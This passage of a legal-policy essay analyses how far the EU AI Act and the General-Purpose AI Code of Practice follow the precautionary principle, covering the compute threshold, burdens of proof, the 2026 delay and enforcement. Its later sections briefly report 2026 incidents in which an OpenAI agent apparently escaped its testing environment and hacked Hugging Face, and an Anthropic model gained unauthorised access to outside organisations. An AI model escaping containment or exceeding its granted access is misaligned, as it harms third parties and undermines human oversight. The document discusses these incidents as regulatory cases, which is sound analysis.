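Amodio, in *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance* (2025), argues that the Act relies too heavily on companies and regulators being able to know and control the risks of AI. She draws on "post-normal science", an approach developed for decisions in which facts are uncertain, values disputed, stakes high and time short. In her view, the legislature recognised that AI systems change and behave unpredictably, but still treated them as objects that can be certified as safe before use. The Act's procedures reduce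 risks to an "acceptable" level but do not require anyone to consider whether a potentially harmful system should be used at all.

Amodio is particularly concerned about technical standards, which turn general requirements such as fairness and robustness into specific tests. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are responsible for most of them. Both invite civil society to take part, but large companies have more staff, money and expertise to shape the drafts. She wants a wider range of people to help write the rules, including the people AI systems affect. For recruitment software, trade unions and rejected applicants could help decide what counts as a fair test, or whether employers should use software to rank people at all.

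Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, makes almost the opposite complaint. He supports risk-based regulation but argues that important parts of the Act do not follow it. He says the legislature did not weigh the benefits of AI against its risks, relied on little empirical evidence and used fixed categories instead of assessing systems case by case. He argues that this led to too much regulation in some areas and too little in others. CCIA Europe, an association of technology companies, supported the study, which Ebers describes as independent academic research. That support is a reason to check his claims against the text of the Act, though not to reject them.

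Amodio thinks the Act emphasises cost-benefit analysis, while Ebers thinks it lacks a proper analysis of benefits. The text mostly supports Ebers. Benefits are one of eleven criteria the Commission must consider when it adds a use to Annex III, and Article 9 does not require providers to weigh benefits separately. Ebers's complaint about fixed categories is also accurate for the scoring program, which remains high-risk however well it performs. But fixed categories have the advantage of preventing a company from using a favourable estimate of its own risks to avoid the rules entirely.

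Ebers and Amodio propose opposite remedies. Ebers wants the Commission to bring the high-risk categories closer to the evidence and give benefits more weight, using its guidelines and its power to amend the list. A recruitment program that was shown to reduce discrimination might then face lighter rules. Amodio wants regulators to admit how little they know and to consider restrictions that a risk calculation alone could not justify.

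Neither remedy fully matches the Commission's 2000 guidelines. The guidelines support Ebers on weighing benefits and costs, but he would depart from them if he required solid proof of risk before a use could be added to the list. Amodio describes precaution as requiring those who promote an activity to show that it is safe, which is stricter than the Commission's case-by-case approach to the burden of proof.

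### Severity before probability

Gasiola and colleagues suggest that the Act already has a way to deal with uncertain probabilities. The Act's definition of risk gives no formula for combining probability and severity. The simplest method is to multiply them, which gives the expected harm.

Suppose harm A has a probability of 10% and a severity of 10, so its expected harm is 1. Harm B has a severity of 1,000, but researchers can say only that its probability is between 0.1% and 5%. Its expected harm is therefore between 1 and 50, which is anywhere from equal to A's to fifty times greater. A regulator who relied on expected harm alone would not know how much more attention B deserved.

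Under a "severity-first" approach, the regulator first considers how severe each harm would be. If the threshold were a severity of 100, B would qualify for closer attention whatever its exact probability, and A would not. The regulator would then consider probability and could move B to a lower risk category if the harm proved very unlikely.

Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implicitly follows this order. The ban on live facial recognition by police does not depend on the probability of harm. Annex III lists uses that could have severe effects, and Article 6(3) then exempts systems that pose no significant risk. They combine this reading with a balancing test that also considers the system's purpose and the costs of regulation.

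The reading fits Annex III reasonably well but fits the exemption less closely. The four conditions in Article 6(3) mainly concern how much a system influences a decision, which affects both the probability and severity of harm. The scoring program has no second stage, because profiling rules out the exemption.

The severity-first approach resembles precaution because doubt about B's probability does not delay action. However, the size of the harm triggers action, not the uncertainty. If researchers established that B's probability was 0.1%, the regulator would still start with B, and any measure would then be preventive rather than precautionary. The approach also assumes that the regulator knows how severe the harm would be, whereas scientists may be unsure whether the harm exists at all.

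Choosing the cautious estimate would be closer to precaution. A regulator who assumed a probability of 5% until better evidence arrived would treat B's expected harm as 50. Gasiola and colleagues mention such estimates as one option among several and recommend calculating risk under more than one interpretation. The severity-first reading therefore shows that the Act is compatible with precaution, but not that the legislature adopted a precautionary approach.

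### The 2026 delay

The Digital Omnibus is the first major revision of the high-risk rules, but new knowledge about risk was not the main reason for it.

In September 2025 Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who wrote a report for the EU on competitiveness, called for a pause in the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were better understood. This reverses the usual precautionary argument, because the reason for caution is uncertainty about the effects of the regulation rather than the technology. The Commission published its proposal to amend the AI Act on 19 November 2025, and the final law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). That was six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

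The rules for uses in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that employment is among the areas affected. The rules for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

The Omnibus also removed machinery from the products to which the high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, and these should apply by 2 August 2028. The legislature wanted to avoid overlapping rules and promised a consistent level of protection. If the Commission meets the deadline, the change will affect where the requirements appear more than how strict they are.

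The European Union explained in the preamble that it delayed the rules because technical standards were late, member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities, and companies faced higher compliance costs than expected. The preamble does not cite any new evidence that high-risk systems are safer than the legislature had believed.

The reasonable case for waiting is that providers can hardly show they meet standards that do not yet exist, and authorities cannot check compliance before they are set up. But the delay leaves job applicants without the planned protection for sixteen months, and the legislature could have introduced simpler temporary duties, such as registering recruitment systems and reporting serious incidents.

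Some programs will be exempt for longer. A provider that lawfully sells the first copy of its scoring program before 2 December 2027 may keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The provider does not have to show that the program is safe to receive this exemption.

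## The rules for the most advanced general-purpose models

For the most advanced general-purpose models, the Act starts from what a model can do rather than from how people use it, because the company that trains the model does not know everything its customers will build with it. A general-purpose model can write code or answer medical questions. By contrast, the provider of a program that scores job applicants knows what the program is for and can test it for that purpose.

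### From computing power to legal duties

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model. Recital 110's examples include the risk that a model makes it easier to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and the risk that people fail to control a model.

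Nobody can measure such a risk directly, so Article 51 uses the amount of computation in training as a substitute. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications.

Engineers usually estimate this figure as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, the estimate is:

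6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25

This model is 20% over the threshold. If the company stopped training after 8 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10^24 and the presumption would not apply, although the model would probably be almost as capable. Nobody has to show in either case that the model has caused harm. The company can calculate the total before training starts, and it must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold.

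Under Article 52, the provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. It might show, for example, that training went badly and the model performs far below its rivals. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model keeps its classification. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

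Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that arise during development
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

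### A partly reversed burden of proof

Vargas and De Gregorio count the threshold among the Act's precautionary elements, and the answers to the first two of the four questions support that view. The legislature had identified possible harms but could not say how probable they were, so it tied the duties to something companies can calculate. The cap on MMT in *Afton* worked similarly. Like that cap, the threshold can also be revised, because Article 51 lets the Commission amend it as technology changes.

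A sceptic could point out that these duties are triggered by capability, not uncertainty, and would still apply if scientists knew exactly how dangerous a model was. But the presumption relies on a count of arithmetic operations, which makes sense only because regulators can't measure the danger of each model.

The presumption also resembles a reversed burden of proof. The provider of a model above the threshold has to show that the model is not dangerous, without the Commission first having to show that it is. Any remaining doubt counts against the provider, as it does against the maker of a pesticide.

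A pesticide maker that cannot prove its product safe may not sell it, whereas an AI company that cannot rebut the presumption may still release its model without approval from any public authority, although it has to carry out the duties in Article 55. If the Commission wants to intervene later, it has to make the case itself. Under Article 93 it can demand measures to reduce a risk when its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". This standard requires more than conjecture but less than proof, so it fits the case law on precaution well. The provider therefore bears the burden of proof on which duties apply, but not on whether the model may be on the market.

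### What the Code of Practice says about precaution

Article 55 contains little detail on how to assess a systemic risk, so the Code of Practice supplies it. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

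That chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, names the precautionary principle. Recital (g) gives the principle an "important role", particularly for systemic risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess because data are missing or poor. This is close to the third condition in the Commission's 2000 guidelines, that uncertainty must remain after an evaluation.

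The recital draws only one consequence from the principle, which is that providers should extrapolate from current trends in the adoption and development of models when they identify systemic risks. For example, if a company's model cannot yet plan a cyberattack but its last three models came steadily closer, the company should not treat the danger as absent. The commitments that follow put this into practice by having signatories estimate when they will have a model that reaches the next level of risk and explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate.

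Recital (g) does not require a company to delay a release because the evidence is incomplete. Other parts of the chapter come closer to requiring this, though they don't use the word "precaution". Under recital (a), providers will often need to use at least state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk, so they will often have to do more demanding work when there is doubt.

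Signatories must also allow for uncertainty when they decide whether to release a model. They define measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on the model's capabilities, and explain how they use them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. They must then add a safety margin, because testers may have missed some of what the model can do, the model may improve later, or users may get round its safeguards. Suppose a company decides that a model would be unacceptable if it solved 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and its new model solves 50%. If earlier tests underestimated models by up to 15 percentage points, the company should assume that the true figure could be as high as 65%, and would have to add safeguards or hold the model back. The Code thus pushes signatories towards a cautious estimate, whereas Article 9 lets the provider of a recruitment program choose between a cautious estimate and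 a favourable one.

The company still sets the tiers and the margin, and it decides whether the result is acceptable. Before release, it must send the AI Office a report that justifies this decision in detail and describes the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The AI Office can question the report, but the company does not have to wait for the Office's agreement.

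Recital (c) adds that assessment and mitigation should be proportionate to the risk. The 2000 guidelines make proportionality a condition of any precautionary measure, so the two recitals are compatible in principle, but they could conflict in practice. A company might argue that a danger with little evidence behind it deserves little scrutiny, and use the lack of data as a reason to collect less. Recital (g) helps counter that argument because it treats missing data as a reason to look further ahead.

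### How much weight the recital carries

A recital in an EU law is not binding by itself. In *Nilsson* (1998), the Court of Justice held that a preamble cannot justify departing from a law's provisions. A recital can still help judges interpret an unclear provision because it comes from the same legislature. Recital (g), however, is poor evidence of what the legislature meant by Articles 51 and 55, because experts wrote it a year after Parliament and the Council had adopted the Act.

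Recital (g) matters more for interpreting the Code itself. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets one of the Code's commitments much as a lawyer would interpret a statute, by considering its wording, context and purpose, and general principles such as proportionality. Under this method, recital (g) is part of the context for every commitment in the chapter. If a signatory ignored an obvious trend when listing its model's risks, the AI Office could cite the recital against the signatory.

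Even then, the AI Office would have to enforce Article 55 rather than the Code. Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and a company that never signed can comply by other means. The recital matters to the wider question mainly because the Commission endorsed a document that names precaution as relevant to these duties, and would find it awkward to argue later that precaution has nothing to do with them.

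### Draghi and the cost to innovation

In his 2024 report for the EU, *The Future of European Competitiveness*, Draghi argued that the EU's stance towards technology companies hampers innovation. He wrote that many EU laws take a precautionary approach, dictating business practices in advance to avert possible risks. His example was the AI Act's computing threshold, which some leading models already exceeded.

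Draghi's definition is broader than the one in EU case law because it would also cover compulsory lift inspections. His example, the threshold, is still a good one, since it rests on real uncertainty. Leading models exceeded the threshold, but that is a weak criticism because the legislature intended it to cover them.

His point about cost is more substantial, and a defender of precaution cannot dismiss it, because the 2000 guidelines require authorities to weigh the costs of acting. A company that can pay for a training run of this size can presumably also pay for safety tests, but legal uncertainty might still lead it to release a model later in Europe or not at all. Draghi did not estimate how often this happens or what it costs, so his example is better evidence that the rule is precautionary than that it is harmful.

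### Should the law regulate models or uses?

Ebers objects that the model rules contradict the Act's risk-based approach, because providers cannot foresee and mitigate concrete risks when customers may use a model for almost anything. He adds that systemic risk cannot be quantified like the other risks in the Act, because it is defined by effects on the market or society as a whole rather than by the probability of a particular harm.

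If Ebers is right, that makes the rules more precautionary. He distinguishes risk from uncertainty, and systemic risk as he describes it is a case of uncertainty. A regulator who could act only on measured risks could not regulate it. His objection therefore counts against the legislature's claim that the whole Act is risk-based, but it does not show that the model rules are unjustified.

Part of his complaint in 2024 was that providers had no guidance on what counts as a systemic risk. The Code has since specified four systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each, but they may use rough categories such as "unlikely" or "critical".

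Ebers makes three further criticisms of the threshold. Risk also depends on factors other than computation, such as a model's design and the context in which people use it. Models trained with less computation can be just as risky as larger ones. And France and Germany lobbied over the number to keep two start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, below it. The Commission can partly answer the first two criticisms by using its power to designate smaller models. The third is harder to answer because, although a court would accept an imprecise number chosen under real uncertainty, one chosen to protect particular companies is a poor guide to danger.

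Howell reaches a conclusion similar to Ebers's, but for different reasons, in *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), a paper from the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank. She argues that regulators developed risk management from the precautionary principle, and that risk management suited older "big data" systems but does not suit generative models, which use a different computing paradigm. She would prefer case-based rules for specific applications.

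She focuses on how the Act classifies applications and describes a rigorous approval process for high-risk ones, but most providers of these assess themselves. The rules for general-purpose models do not classify applications at all, so her criticism misses the part of the Act written for the models she is concerned about. She is right that a provider cannot test a generative model for every possible use. The Code addresses this with open-ended testing and monitoring after release, which reduce the problem but do not remove it.

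Events in the summer of 2026 exposed a gap in the proposals of both Howell and Ebers. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and how an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Rules for recruitment software or medical chatbots would not have covered these incidents, because the danger came from the models' abilities and not from any customer's application.

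### Is there too little precaution?

Writing for ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, Muller and Teilhard De Chardin, in *GPAI Code of Practice*, welcome the Code overall but find its precautionary measures "limited". The Code does not require anyone to approve a particular model before deployment, and they think it fails to address risks from models that companies use only internally. They also object that providers decide for themselves which systemic risks are acceptable.

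The lack of prior approval weakens the rules but does not stop them from being precautionary, because the 2000 guidelines do not always require such approval. The objection that companies judge their own risks is stronger, as it was for Article 9, because a company that has spent heavily on a model has an interest in finding the risk acceptable.

The criticism about internal models is only partly fair, because signatories to the Code promise to assess risks throughout a model's life and to continue development only if the risks are acceptable. But the Code allows lighter tests earlier, as long as a full assessment is done before the model goes on the market. The Hugging Face attack shows why a full assessment at that point may come too late.

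### The ageing threshold

By 2026 the threshold was in dispute. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that it reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

As training runs grow, the threshold covers models that are no longer among the most advanced, which is a reason to raise it. But as training becomes more efficient, smaller models gain abilities that once required far more computation, and Muller and Teilhard De Chardin warn that the rules may not cover them. Raising the threshold would increase that risk.

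The Act adds to the difficulty by defining "high-impact" as comparable to the best models available. An ageing model can therefore lose this status because its competitors improve, even though a model that could help someone build a weapon in 2024 can still do so in 2026. Multiplying the threshold by ten would remove the presumption for the 200-billion-parameter model in the example, even if nobody had learned anything new about its safety. A precautionary regulator would want evidence about the models between the old and new thresholds before making the change, and would meanwhile designate dangerous models below the threshold individually.

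On the fourth question, the model rules have a better mechanism than the bans, because the Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. But the MMT directive set a date by which the Commission had to report, whereas Article 51 requires it to act "when necessary". The Commission can therefore postpone a decision that would be unpopular whether it raised or lowered the threshold.

### Enforcement since August 2026

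The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Through the AI Office, it can now demand documents, evaluate models and order a provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a provider can be fined just for refusing a request for information (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

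The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked how much access companies give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release.

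In September a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Before ordering a recall, the Commission would normally hold a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. By mid-October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's incidents, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but Constantin cites the Euronews report that the AI Office found them insufficient.

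The investigation raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. Some lawyers think it does not, because Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But Article 55 expressly includes systemic risks that stem from a model's development. One way to reconcile the two is to apply Article 55 to the development of models already on sale in some version, and the exemption to all others. If the lawyers' reading prevails, the most precautionary part of the Act will not cover the stage at which these dangers first appeared.

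The incidents have also changed how the AI Office has to justify acting. Action against AI agents that break into other organisations' computers is now closer to prevention, because the harm has happened and its immediate cause is known. Precaution is still needed for uncertain harms, such as a model helping a novice make a biological weapon.

### The advisers' statement of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group issued a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They argue that traditional guard rails are no longer enough for AI and that the EU should enforce the AI Act without weakening it. In the abstract they call for a "proportionate, risk-based approach", the same language the legislature used in the Act, and do not mention precaution.

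Some of the advice is still close to precaution. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) summarises the four recommendations, one of which is to match the pace of development and deployment to the danger. The advisers want stronger testing and safeguards for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. Reversibility matters most under uncertainty, because a regulator who later learns that a decision was wrong can correct it only if its effects are not permanent.

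They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that develop them. This would address the main weakness in how the model rules handle the burden of proof, which is that the provider produces most of the evidence and is the first to judge it. The Commission has the legal power to run its own tests, but the AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).
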